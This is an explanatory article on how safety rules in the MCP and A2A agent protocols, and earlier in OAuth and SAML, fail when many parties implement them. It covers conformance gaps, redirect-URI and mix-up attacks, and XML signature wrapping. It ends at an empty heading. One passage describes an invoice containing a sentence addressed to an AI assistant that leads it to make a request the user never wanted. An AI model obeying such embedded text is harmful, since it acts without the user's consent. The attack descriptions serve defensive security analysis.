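# Do safety guarantees in agent protocols survive when many parties implement them?

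## What do agent protocols promise, and who has to keep the promise?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as opening a file, querying a service or asking another program for help. An agent protocol is a set of message formats and rules that lets such a program work with tools and agents that strangers built. Two of the most widely adopted are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, while A2A lets one agent find another and hand it a task. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that A2A joined in August 2026.

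*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Without a shared standard, N applications and M tools need N×M separate connectors. With one, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of N+M implementations. Ten applications and a hundred tools would need 110 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors. But any of the 1,000 possible pairs may still have to work together, usually without their developers having tested that combination, and a rule holds between them only if the developer responsible for applying it has written the code to do so. MCP is now widely used, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries.

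### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Both protocols are written specifications that use capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote in 1997 for internet standards documents, defines these words. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets a developer depart from a rule for a valid reason in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY makes a feature optional, though a program without the feature still has to work with one that has it. Nobody checks whether a developer who departs from a SHOULD has weighed the consequences, and the resulting code can be the same either way.

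Writers also use "must" and "should" as ordinary English, so in 2017 Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 specified that these words have their special meanings only in capitals. The overview of the November 2025 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025) included the principle that hosts (the AI applications) "must obtain explicit user consent before exposing user data to servers", in lower case. RFC 8174 allows text to be binding without any keyword, so it is arguable whether this principle is binding. Anyone who compiles a list of testable rules from the capitalised words will miss it.

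### One request, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to find the overdue invoices of a customer in Lisbon and have the company's translation agency translate a reminder letter into Portuguese. The invoices are in an accounting system that offers its data through MCP. The agency runs its own agent, which can be reached through A2A. At every step, different programs have to check who is speaking, what that party may do, whether the user consented, and whether the message is valid.

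In MCP's terms, the assistant is the host. For each server it uses, meaning a program that offers tools or data, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns consent and security policy to the host. The full conversation also stays with the host, so that the accounting server receives only what it needs to find invoices. This division is deliberate, since the page's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build. The drawback is that much of the manager's safety depends on the host, and the server's developer knows nothing about it.

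Before the assistant can read invoices, it may have to log in. It may not, because under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) the whole login mechanism is optional, and a server without it still conforms. Remote servers that do use it follow OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act on an account held at another:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and points to an authorization server, the service that asks for the user's consent and issues access tokens.
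2. The client opens the manager's browser at the authorization server, and she approves.
3. The browser returns to the client with a code. If the reply names the authorization server that sent it, the client MUST check that this is the one it had chosen.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token and attaches the token to every later request.

The guarantee about what the assistant may do now depends on several programs. The authorization server has to ask the right person. The client MUST state which MCP server the token is for when it requests the token. The MCP server MUST check that the token was meant for it, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other token. If the accounting server omits that check, a token that the manager granted for her calendar might give access to the ledger, and neither the client nor the authorization server would detect it.

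The token determines whether a request is permitted. Requests and results usually also carry the name of the program that sent them, but that name doesn't prove the sender's identity. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes it as a self-reported label for display and debugging, and says programs SHOULD NOT base security decisions on it.

Next the client sends a request named tools/list, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool takes. The language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, such as one that finds invoices by customer. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there SHOULD always be a human who can deny the call, and that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. Only the host can show the prompt and let a person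 deny the call. The server receives the request but cannot tell whether anyone approved it.

The client then sends tools/call with the customer's name. The server MUST reject a request that lacks a required field, and it MUST validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what it sends back. The client SHOULD validate the result before the model reads it. The page's list of security duties uses MUST for all of the server's duties and only SHOULD for the client's, which is a little odd because the design puts the host in charge of consent.

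Once it has the invoices, the assistant drafts the letter and contacts the agency. The assistant acts as an A2A client, and the agency's agent acts as an A2A server. The client fetches the agency's Agent Card from a fixed address on the agency's website. The card, which the agency writes about itself, lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agency MAY sign the card cryptographically, and clients SHOULD verify a signature before they trust a card. If the card is unsigned, the assistant's only evidence of whom it is dealing with is the encrypted connection. Production systems MUST encrypt, but checking the server's certificate is only a SHOULD for the client.

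The rules are stricter for the agency's server, which MUST authenticate every incoming request according to the requirements in its card and MUST run an authorization check on every operation. The agency decides what that check consists of.

The client sends the letter in a message. The agency's agent either replies directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and moves through defined states: submitted, working, and finally completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If the client sends a message to a task that has already ended, the server must return an error, even if the message is well formed. The agent can also pause a task when it needs authorization, such as a person's approval for a destructive step. It does this by putting the task into a state that passes the request to its client, and a client that is itself working for another agent can pass the request on to that agent. A2A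 therefore provides a way to ask for consent, but whether an agent uses it before a given action depends on whoever built the agent.

The translation comes back as an artifact (A2A's term for the output of a task) and the task closes. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque by design, so the assistant cannot determine how the translation was produced. The agency's agent may have looked up terms through its own MCP server, or passed the letter on to a freelancer's agent. Lotfi and colleagues note that authentication in A2A runs hop by hop, so the freelancer's agent could authenticate the agency but not the manager. The manager agreed to a translation, but nothing in the exchange records whether she also agreed to let a freelancer read who owes her money.

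### Specification, SDK and product

Developers have to implement these rules in code, which they do in two layers, the SDK and the product. The specification itself consists of text and a formal description of the messages. A software development kit (SDK) turns part of that text into a library that decodes each incoming message, checks it against the declared format and passes it to the developer's own code. The product is the software that the office manager installs or the accounting firm runs on its machines, and its developers have to add whatever the SDK leaves to them. For example, an SDK can reject a message with a missing field, but it can't decide which operations need a confirmation prompt, and it has no information about which employees may see which ledger.

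The layers also change at different speeds. On July 28, 2026, MCP's maintainers published a new version that removed the opening handshake and the session, making each request self-contained, and released SDKs for it at the same time. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products that day, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation said that programs that had relied on sessions would need further migration work even with an up-to-date SDK.

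Engineers call such a population heterogeneous, and its members differ in programming language and protocol version as well as in company. The SDKs listed as ready for MCP's July version are in TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, and a check that one language's data library includes may have to be written by hand in another. The two sides of an exchange may also run different versions. An MCP client MUST accept results that lack a field the July version made compulsory, because older servers do not send it. An A2A server MUST treat an empty version header as version 0.3. One sample Agent Card in Ghumare's guide lists the same agent six times, once for each combination of three connection types and two versions.

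Configuration matters as much, because two copies of the same server give their users different guarantees if only one has login switched on. The JavaScript sample in the same guide starts its server with an option named `noAuthentication`, which is reasonable on a developer's laptop but much less reasonable if someone copies the line onto a public machine.

An agent's behavior also depends on its model. Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers can put an agent built on OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS Bedrock or another provider behind an A2A address with a few lines of code. These agents look alike from outside, but the model reads the tool descriptions and often influences whether the agent stops to ask, so two products with identical protocol code may still treat the same request differently.

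### The conformance gap

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, a study of MCP's official SDKs, supply a definition that makes "the code does not follow the specification" precise. Let C be the set of rules that the specification states, and V(I) the set of those rules that an implementation I enforces. The conformance gap is what is left of C after one takes away V(I):

Gap(I) = C \ V(I)

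C consists of structural rules and behavioural rules. Structural rules govern the contents of a message by requiring a field, fixing a value, listing permitted values, or setting a range, format or length. Behavioural rules govern what a program may send or do at a given point in an exchange.

Sun and colleagues illustrate a structural gap with a feature that lets an MCP server request text from the host's language model. The server may attach preferences about which model the host should use, including costPriority, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight to put on a low price. They write such a rule as four items, which here are the type of message (the preferences object inside the server's request), the place in it (the field costPriority), the kind of constraint ("range") and the expected value ([0, 1]). Version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK declares the field as an optional decimal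 number with no bounds, and it accepted 1001.0 when they tried it. The range rule is therefore in the gap, because it belongs to C but not to V(I), which does include the rule that costPriority is a number, since the library enforces it.

This omission probably doesn't matter much here. If a host adds up weighted scores for cost, speed and intelligence, cost would far outweigh the other two, and the server would have more influence over the choice of model than the rule allows. The same kind of omission is more worrying in a field that should hold a web address, since later code may display or fetch whatever the field contains.

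Behavioural gaps are harder to see because each message can be valid on its own. In the version of MCP that the study examined, a client could declare that it supported showing the user a form but not sending the user to a web address. A server was then not allowed to make web-address requests. Such a request would still be well formed, so a program could recognise it as forbidden only by comparing it with the client's earlier declaration.

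Under this definition, a gap belongs to one implementation of one version, and a product built on a faulty SDK can make up for the SDK's gap by adding its own check. Each role needs a separate count, because a server's compliance does not satisfy a rule that binds the host. On the behavioural side, Sun and colleagues count only mandatory rules, so they would not count a host's failure to show a confirmation prompt as a gap.

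### Four ways to lose a guarantee

An implementation with no gap can therefore still leave the office manager unprotected. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a formal analysis of MCP, A2A and other agent protocols, separates properties that a specification mandates from those it only recommends and those it doesn't mention, and treats combinations of protocols as a separate problem. A guarantee can therefore be missing in four ways: an implementation omits a mandated property, the specification only recommends the property, the specification doesn't mention it, or it fails when protocols are combined.

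The specification may leave out a safety guarantee altogether. A2A, for example, has no rule that an agent can delegate only the powers it was given. Every implementation can then follow the specification perfectly and still lack the protection. Fixing this requires adding the rule to the specification and then updating every implementation.

A specification can also make the guarantee optional, as with signatures on Agent Cards. A developer can require signed cards, but the client will then reject every agent that follows the protocol without signing its card. That gives developers a strong commercial reason not to require signatures.

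A rule can also be mandatory but missing from the code. This is a conformance gap in the strict sense, and costPriority is a clear example because the rule is exact, the omission is easy to demonstrate, and a patch to one library fixes it for everyone who updates. Other cases are less clear. Zheng and Zhang point out that MCP servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, but the reference SDK did no sanitizing when they examined it. However, the rule applies to servers, and an SDK could reasonably leave sanitizing to the people who build them. It is also unclear what sanitizing a paragraph of English would involve.

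Finally, a combination of protocols can be unsafe even when each part is sound. Suppose one of the invoices contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, and after reading it the model asks the translation agency for something the manager never wanted. The MCP messages are valid, and the A2A request comes from an authenticated client that is authorized to send it, so the agency's server has no grounds to refuse. Zheng and Zhang built formal models of five such combinations and found 20 violations of principles they had defined themselves. This is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it would cause harm in practice. It is also the hardest of these faults to assign to anyone, because nobody maintains the whole route through the accounting server, the assistant and the agency's agent, though each has its own maintainer.

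## Why did OAuth logins keep failing after the protocol was proved secure?

MCP bases its login on OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012. OAuth is the closest thing agent protocols have to a long-term test, because many companies implemented it separately and researchers have spent more than a decade checking the results. In 2016, three of those researchers proved OAuth secure under stated conditions, but faulty logins kept appearing.

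### The address that receives the login

Before any login takes place, a developer registers the client with a provider, the company or institution that runs the authorization server. The provider assigns the client a public identifier and usually a secret. The developer gives the provider one or more redirect URIs, the web addresses to which the provider may send a user's browser back. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, set out the usual kind of login in detail. For the office manager whose assistant needs her invoices, it would run like this:

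1. The manager chooses to connect her accounting service. The client picks a fresh random value called the state, ties it to her browser session, and sends her browser to the provider with the client's identifier, a redirect URI and the state.
2. The provider checks the redirect URI against the registered one and asks her to log in and approve.
3. The provider creates a single-use code and sends her browser to the redirect URI with the code and the state attached.
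4. The client checks that the state is the one it stored for her session. If it isn't, somebody else may have started this login.
5. The client sends the code directly to the provider, together with its identifier, its secret and the redirect URI again. The provider checks that it issued this code to this client, that the secret is right, that the redirect URI is the same as in step 1, and that nobody has used the code before.
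6. The provider returns an access token, and the client attaches it to its requests for invoices.

At step 3 the provider has no direct connection to the client, so it redirects the manager's browser to an address given in the login request. Anyone could have written that request, because the client's identifier is public. Suppose an attacker gets the manager to open a login link containing a different address, and the provider accepts it. She sees the provider's real login page and approves a client she knows, and then her browser delivers the code to the wrong address.

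The secret in step 5 doesn't always stop an attacker from using a stolen code. The attacker can begin a login at the same client and insert the code there. The client then redeems the code with its own secret and connects the manager's account to the attacker's session. An extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is meant to prevent this. The client generates a random value for each login, sends a scrambled form of it in step 1 and reveals the original in step 5, so that a code works only in the login that produced it.

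### What the proof covers

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz built a mathematical model in which any number of browsers, clients and providers can run OAuth's four login variants at once. The attacker can read, block and forge anything on the network that cryptography does not protect, and can take over any browser, client or provider at any time. Earlier formal work had mostly left out how browsers handle redirects, cookies and windows, a serious omission because OAuth sends its most sensitive message through a browser.

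Their first attempts at a proof failed and exposed four attacks. In one, which they called the mix-up attack, a client works with several providers and the attacker runs one of them. The attacker tricks the client into treating a login at an honest provider as a login at the attacker's. The honest provider issues a code, and at step 5 the client sends it to the attacker, because the reply at step 3 doesn't identify its sender. The fix is to include the provider's identity in the reply and have the client check it. MCP clients must now make this check whenever the reply includes the identity.

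Another attack exposes the user's password. One type of web redirect makes the browser resend the form it just submitted. If a provider uses this redirect right after the user submits the login form, the browser sends the username and password to the client, which may be malicious. The 2012 standard explicitly described the choice of redirect as an implementation detail.

The other two attacks leave a user logged in to the attacker's account. One works because the state value can leak to other websites through the header in which a browser sends the address of the previous page. The other affects clients that guess the provider from the address where the reply arrives instead of remembering which one the user picked. Fett and colleagues reproduced all four attacks on real software, including a Facebook development kit and the New York Times website, and the IETF's OAuth working group confirmed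 them.

The theorem therefore applies to a repaired version of OAuth, and it establishes three properties. Authorization means that an attacker cannot obtain a resource that an honest client may use at some provider for some user unless the provider, the user's browser, or a client she had trusted with her password is corrupt. Authentication means that, with the same exceptions, an attacker cannot obtain a session at an honest client under the user's name. Session integrity means that a login completes only if the user started one and, if the provider is honest, only under the identity she chose. Fett and colleagues proved session integrity only against attackers who run websites but don't control the network, because a network attacker can overwrite cookies and so compromise most web sessions, with or without OAuth.

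The theorem applies only if developers get several things right. Every address in the exchange must use encryption, and each login must get a new state value. A client that uses a token to identify a user must check that the provider issued the token to that client. Honest sites must have no untrusted third-party scripts, no flaws that let outsiders insert scripts, and no open redirectors, which are pages that forward a browser to whatever address a link specifies.

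Surprisingly, the proof does not require exact matching of redirect URIs. The model lets providers compare only the origin, roughly the domain name, as Facebook did by default at the time. The guarantee can still hold because the proof assumes that no page on an honest client's site leaks the code, even if the code arrives at the wrong page. But that assumption then has to be true of every page that anyone at the client's company publishes, including people who have never heard of OAuth.

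The model also gives every token full access to the user's data and leaves out expiry and revocation, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a token that the manager granted for reading invoices would also let the assistant change them. Fett and colleagues noted that real sites might break the proof's conditions, for example by including untrusted scripts, and wrote that OAuth's security cannot be guaranteed where developers ignore the guidelines.

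### What developers had built

Many developers ignored OAuth's security recommendations or had never read them. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) reports that Eric Chen and colleagues surveyed 600 popular mobile apps in 2014 and found almost 60% of the OAuth implementations incorrect. A repeat survey two years later found no improvement. These faults were in clients, and a 2015 study found that many websites were also at fault because they lacked protection against cross-site request forgery.

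Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested OAuth providers with a tool called OAuch, which registers with a provider like any other client. Each of its 113 tests checks one security rule, often by sending something the rule forbids. For example, OAuch requests a token without presenting the client's secret, and the provider fails if it issues the token. The team ran the tool on 100 providers in public use, 75 of them from the 10,000 top-ranked websites and the rest from the top million.

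The average provider failed about a third of the tests that applied to it (34% in the paper's abstract, 33% in its results). By requirement level, the average failure rates were 20% for MUST, 56% for SHOULD and 81% for MAY. Popularity made no visible difference, since the top 200 sites did about as badly as those ranked below 10,000. Several of the results bear directly on the checks in steps 2 and 5:

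| What the provider should do | Providers that did not | Force of the rule at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Match the redirect URI exactly (step 2) | 47% | Mandatory in draft guidance |
| Compare the redirect URI again (step 5) | 37% | Mandatory since 2012 |
| Refuse a code that has already served once | 14% | Mandatory since 2012 |
| Demand the client's secret, where one exists (step 5) | 11% | Mandatory since 2012 |
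| Support PKCE | 79% | Mandatory in draft guidance |

Philippaerts and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 providers left at least one known threat wholly unmitigated, with an average of about four each. They called a threat unmitigated when a provider had none of the countermeasures listed for it in their extended version of OAuth's threat model. This doesn't mean that an attacker could break into 97 services. The model assumes an attacker who has unlimited resources, can eavesdrop between client and provider, and may have one of the parties as an accomplice. The team also assumed that clients do nothing to protect themselves. Some of the threats are fairly mild; for example, a provider loses marks if its tokens last longer than an hour.

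Evidence supports their pessimism about clients. The team looked at websites offering login through 12 well-known services, including Google, Microsoft and Apple. Hardly any of these sites used PKCE or the comparable protection in OpenID Connect, the login standard built on top of OAuth, and the team easily found a vulnerable site for every service. They also tried four kinds of attack on providers that the tool had flagged, and found that its false positive and false negative rates were both just under 1.5%. One of the attacks was less realistic than the others because the team had to write its own client to demonstrate the harm. It relied on a flaw in nine of the 21 providers that supported PKCE, which skipped the protection if an attacker had removed the client's value from the first request.

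The study's tool also tests only 33 of the roughly 60 mandatory security requirements in the 2012 standard. Another 15 apply to clients. Nearly all the rest, such as how a provider stores passwords, can't be checked from outside, so a provider with a perfect score could still violate them.

Some operators knew about the omissions. They said that a stricter check would break existing clients, that the client could deal with the threat itself, or that the newer guidance was only a draft and so not binding. Most operators were unaware of the omissions. They had relied on assumptions that were no longer true, trusted a library to handle security when its default settings did not, or written their own version because OAuth looked simple.

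Every operator received a detailed report and had a year to act on it. *Revisiting OAuth 2.0 Compliance* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, found that providers had become more compliant over two years but that a substantial number still lacked fundamental countermeasures. The reports may have caused some of the improvement, in which case untested providers probably improved less.

### Sixteen providers and one vague sentence

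Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally*, re-examined the check in step 2, suspecting that a provider could follow the standard and still get it wrong. They tested 464 working logins between 378 sites and 16 providers, drawn from the 15,000 top-ranked websites. In each login they changed the path of the redirect URI, the part after the domain name, using 20 known ways of confusing software that reads web addresses. Six of the 16 providers sent the browser to the altered address. In a second experiment, with their own client, they added an extra parameter so that the client would receive two codes, one of them chosen by the attacker. Ten providers allowed this. Twelve of the 16 had at least one of the two faults.

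Neither fault alone is enough to steal an account. The code still goes to the client's own website, so an attacker needs another weakness there to obtain it and must then pass the second comparison in step 5. GitHub and the Korean provider NAVER also did not perform that comparison correctly, so an attacker could completely take over an account if the client's site had a weakness that exposed the code.

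The theorem is still true, but its assumption about honest sites fails for some real sites. An altered path can move the code from a carefully written login page to any forgotten page on the same domain, and if that page is an open redirector, it sends the code off the site. Innocenti and colleagues carried out such a takeover on a real site whose open redirector had been publicly known since 2018 but had not been fixed, presumably because it looked harmless. They also found login data leaking to third parties, many of them advertising networks, in 46 of the 464 logins.

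### Was the specification correct?

Some of OAuth's faults came from implementations that broke the standard and others from the standard itself, although people often sum up its history as a correct specification with wrong implementations. A provider that accepts a code twice breaks a rule that is hard to misread. The standard also requires the redirect URI in step 5 to be identical to the one in step 1, if the client supplied one there, yet GitHub's documentation marked it as optional in step 5. But the mix-up attack worked on clients that did everything the 2012 standard required, and the attack on passwords worked on providers that followed the standard's wording on redirects.

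Matching the redirect URI is a harder case. The 2012 standard requires authorization servers to use "simple string comparison" and refers to an older standard on web addresses. The older standard describes comparing two strings character by character until both end, a pair differs, or one string ends before the other, but it doesn't specify which of these outcomes counts as a match. Innocenti and colleagues argue that a provider could therefore accept an address that begins with the registered one and then continues. They attribute the providers' faults to under-specified requirements, not mere bugs.

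This seems too generous to the providers. The passage is about testing strings for equality, and few programmers would call two strings of different lengths equal. Ten of the 16 providers worked from the same text and did not accept an altered path. An outside test also cannot show whether a provider misread the standard, was lenient on purpose, or had a bug.

Still, the wording was not clear enough. Philippaerts and colleagues read the 2012 standard as recommending exact matching, while Innocenti and colleagues quote a "MUST" from it. Fett and colleagues note that a client could register a pattern instead of a full address, which leaves no single string to match. In *FAPI2*, an OpenID issue tracker entry prompted by a proposed change to certification tests, a contributor relayed a colleague's worry that OAuth was not explicit enough about exact matching.

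The argument that the standard is under-specified is stronger for the duplicated code. The standard requires providers to keep any parameters already in a redirect URI and to sanitize the values they receive, but it doesn't explain how. A provider could reasonably have kept the extra parameter to comply with the standard.

### Stricter rules, and what they leave to the client

The IETF responded with *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which removes the room for judgment by requiring authorization servers to match redirect URIs exactly, except for the port number when an app on the user's own device receives the reply. Matching URIs against patterns had proved too complex to implement and manage. For instance, a developer might intend a wildcard to cover any subdomain of a company's site, but the server might let it match any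 characters, including someone else's domain. Even a correctly handled wildcard fails if an attacker takes over a subdomain the company has abandoned.

After Innocenti and colleagues reported their results, the working group clarified the requirement, and the final text requires the server to ensure that the two addresses are equal. RFC 9700 also turns assumptions of the 2016 proof into rules. Clients and authorization servers MUST NOT have open redirectors, and a client that uses several authorization servers MUST defend against mix-up attacks. Authorization servers MUST support PKCE. Daniel Fett, the proof's first author, is one of the RFC's four authors.

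A first draft of the guidance addressed redirect URIs in 2017, and the October 2023 draft of the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2023) already required exact matching, but the final version did not appear until January 2025. The delay mattered because some operators had told Philippaerts and colleagues that they would not follow a draft. In the 2022 measurements, providers were almost three times less likely to implement a requirement found only in the draft guidance than one also in the original standard.

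Existing servers also don't change until someone updates them. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules may break existing systems, and they ask developers to upgrade as soon as feasible. They also say that OAuth 2.1, a revision of the main specification still under development when they wrote, will incorporate their recommendations. That should help developers who read only the main specification.

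Exact matching would have blocked the altered addresses that Innocenti and colleagues used. It does less against the attacks in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 draft that would extend RFC 9700. One of them works even with exact matching in place. A single client (the draft's example is an AI agent service) connects to many tools, some of which the public can contribute. The user starts to connect a malicious tool, whose server redirects her browser to an honest provider she has used before. That provider checks the redirect URI, finds it correct and returns a code to the client. But the client has recorded this login as belonging to the malicious tool, so it sends the code there. The provider has made no mistake, so the client has to notice that the reply arrived at one tool's address while the session belonged to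 another. The draft makes that comparison a MUST.

PKCE similarly fails to stop another attack that Würtele and colleagues describe, in which an attacker starts a login and gets a victim to finish it. The client may then attach the victim's data to the attacker's account. PKCE ties the end of a login to its beginning, but here the victim's browser makes both the request and the reply that PKCE connects, so PKCE's values match. To prevent the attack, the client has to check separately that the same person started and finished the login.

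The draft also covers brokers, services that handle logins for many applications. Some brokers register once with an authorization server and use that registration for all their customers. If the office manager approves access for her assistant through such a broker, another company's application that uses the same broker can reach her data without her seeing a prompt. Under the draft, a broker must either have each application registered separately or show its own consent screen naming the application. An authorization server can't compensate for a broker that does neither, because every request from that broker carries the same identifier.

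## How could altered SAML messages pass a signature check?

Most of the OAuth faults came from missing or loose checks. The faults in the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) were more confusing, because an attacker could log in as someone else even when the software checked the signature and found it valid. Companies use SAML for single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once with her employer and then use many other services. GitHub alone handles about a million SAML messages every business day.

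Suppose the office manager's accounting service accepts logins from her employer, which runs an identity provider, a server that confirms who its employees are. A typical login has four steps:

1. The manager opens the accounting service, which sends her browser to the identity provider with a login request.
2. The identity provider logs her in, writes an assertion (a statement of who she is and how long the statement is valid) and signs it.
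3. Her browser receives the signed response and delivers it to the accounting service.
4. The accounting service verifies the signature, reads her name or email address from the assertion and opens her account.

Because the response travels through the manager's browser, she can edit it on the way. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, since she is at one end of it. The service relies on the signature to detect whether she has changed the response to identify her as the finance director.

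### What the signature covers

SAML messages are written in XML, a text format that nests labelled elements inside one another. An XML signature can cover one element and leave out the rest, whereas in older formats the signer hashes the whole document and appends the signature at the end (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012, *On Breaking SAML*). In SAML, the signature sits inside the element it protects and refers to that element by an ID.

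To check such a signature, a program finds the element with that ID and removes the signature from it. It converts the rest to a canonical form, because XML allows several ways of writing the same content, and hashes the result. The hash must match a digest recorded in the signature. Finally, the program uses the identity provider's public key to verify the short block that contains the digest and the ID. Only this block is signed directly, and the digest ties it to the assertion, so anything in the document outside the referenced element is unprotected.

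GitHub's engineers point out that the check is circular, because a program has to parse the SAML response to find the signature it uses to decide whether to trust that response.

### How wrapping works

The accounting service's code usually has two components. One verifies the signature and returns true or false. The other searches the document for an assertion and reads the user's identity from it. An unaltered response normally contains a single assertion, so both components examine the same one.

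In XML signature wrapping, an attacker with an ordinary account obtains a genuine signed assertion about himself and adds an unsigned one that names the finance director. If he arranges the document suitably, the component that checks the signature follows the ID to the genuine assertion and correctly returns true. The component that reads the user's name finds the forged assertion first and correctly reads the name in it. The attack doesn't break any cryptography, and testing either component alone would find nothing wrong.

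Somorovsky and colleagues spent 18 months testing 14 SAML systems for this attack. They assumed a weak attacker who needs no control of the network and only one signed message from the identity provider, even an expired one. To guide their tests, they listed the possible arrangements of the forged assertion, the genuine one and the signature (24 in the simplest case). They also tried leaving out the signature.

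| Result in 2012 | Systems |
|---|---|
| Open to wrapping | Guanxi, Higgins, IBM XS40, OIOSAML, OneLogin, OpenAM, OpenSAML, Salesforce, WSO2 |
| Open to wrapping, and accepted an assertion without a valid signature | Apache Axis2, JOSSO |
| Accepted an assertion without a signature, but resisted wrapping | OpenAthens (Java version) |
| Resisted every test | Microsoft SharePoint 2010, SimpleSAMLphp |

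Of the 14, 11 were open to wrapping and only two passed every test. Signing the whole response instead of just the assertion did not help, since Guanxi, JOSSO and WSO2 did that and still failed.

OpenSAML's failure is the most instructive because its developers had anticipated the problem. The library compared the ID that the signature referred to with the ID of the assertion it was about to use, and it rejected documents in which two elements had the same ID. But it relied on another library to find the duplicates, and a bug in that library made it miss those in parts of the document where SAML allows free content. When two elements had the same ID, the Java and C++ versions of that second library returned different ones.

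After the researchers reported the flaw, Salesforce began accepting only messages with one assertion. The researchers tested this fix by hand and considered it secure. Some months later, an automated tool they had since written found another way to arrange an altered message so that it was accepted.

### Two repairs

Somorovsky and colleagues count an attack as successful if the second component bases the service's decision on the forged assertion. The result of the signature check can't show whether an attack succeeded, because the check passes in every wrapping attack.

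In their first repair, the verifying component passes on only the parts of the document that it hashed. A forged assertion never reaches the component that reads the identity, unless the attacker can forge a signature. That component may need some of the surrounding document, so they suggest keeping the unsigned elements that enclose a signed one, after deleting any text directly inside those enclosing elements.

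The second repair keeps the document whole. The verifying component picks a random value r, *l* bits long, attaches it to the signed element and hands r over with the document. The reading component accepts an assertion only if it carries r. The attacker then has to forge a signature or guess r, so

Pr(attacker wins) ≤ max{break_sig, 2^(−*l*)}

where break_sig is the probability of forging a signature. With 128 bits, the chance of guessing r is about 3 in 10^39. The difficulty is more mundane: SAML's format rules don't allow the extra attribute, so a marked message would fail a later format check. The team suggested a kind of XML annotation that those rules ignore.

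SimpleSAMLphp already did something close to the first repair. It checked the response's format and copied each assertion into a separate tree. For each tree, it then confirmed that the signature referred to the tree's root, verified the signature, and read the identity from the same tree.

### The right element, the wrong text

In 2018 Kelby Ludwig of the security company Duo showed that a service could find the right element and still misread it. XML allows comments, which programs are supposed to ignore. Auth0, another login company, explained that the conversion to canonical form usually removes comments before hashing, so someone can add one to a signed assertion without invalidating the signature. But when an element contained a comment, some libraries returned only the text before it. The service then checked a signature on the full username but acted on a shortened one, which might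 belong to somebody else.

CERT/CC's *Multiple SAML libraries may allow authentication bypass via incorrect XML canonicalization* (2018), a notice from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, listed 26 vendors, of which seven were affected, 16 were not, and three were unknown. Many of these entries rely on the vendors' own statements, and the notice counted Okta as unaffected after it had reviewed and patched its code, so 16 is probably a slight overcount.

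### One document, two parsers

The Ruby-SAML library, which GitLab and many other products use, had two serious failures in quick succession. In August 2024, a researcher known as ahacker1 reported in *Unauthenticated SAML Login Bypass via Incorrect XPath* (2024) that the library accepted a digest from outside the block the identity provider had signed. So although the library did check the assertion against a digest, an attacker could have supplied that digest.

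The maintainers fixed this. GitHub was considering the library for its own logins and paid researchers to examine it, and in November ahacker1 and GitHub's own security researcher each found a way to bypass the signature check. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) traces both bypasses to the library's use of two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, which could find different signatures in the same specially crafted document. The library took the expected digest from the signature one parser found and the signed block from the signature the other found. A forged assertion could therefore pass the digest check while a genuine signed block passed the signature check, because the library didn't confirm that both checks used the same signature.

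Removing one parser would have remedied the flaw, but it would also have broken software built on the library. According to GitHub, the library would have been secure even with two parsers if it had taken the digest from the block whose signature it had just verified. The maintainer released a fix in March 2025, four months after the report.

In December 2025, PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* showed that version 1.12.4, one of the two patched releases, was still vulnerable. The patch had blocked the known ways of making the two parsers disagree but kept both parsers, and the researchers found new ways. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) describes this as an incomplete fix. A related flaw, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), came from the conversion to canonical form. PortSwigger explains that when the conversion failed, the library received an empty string instead of an error and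 hashed it, so the digest no longer depended on the assertion's contents. PortSwigger presents this as proof that incremental fixes are insufficient. That is a bit strong, because neither flaw affected the other patched release, 1.18.0.

*CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) analyses a similar flaw in the JavaScript library Node-SAML. The flaw combined a departure from the canonicalization standard with a difference in how parsers read the same XML.

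### The old faults in 2026

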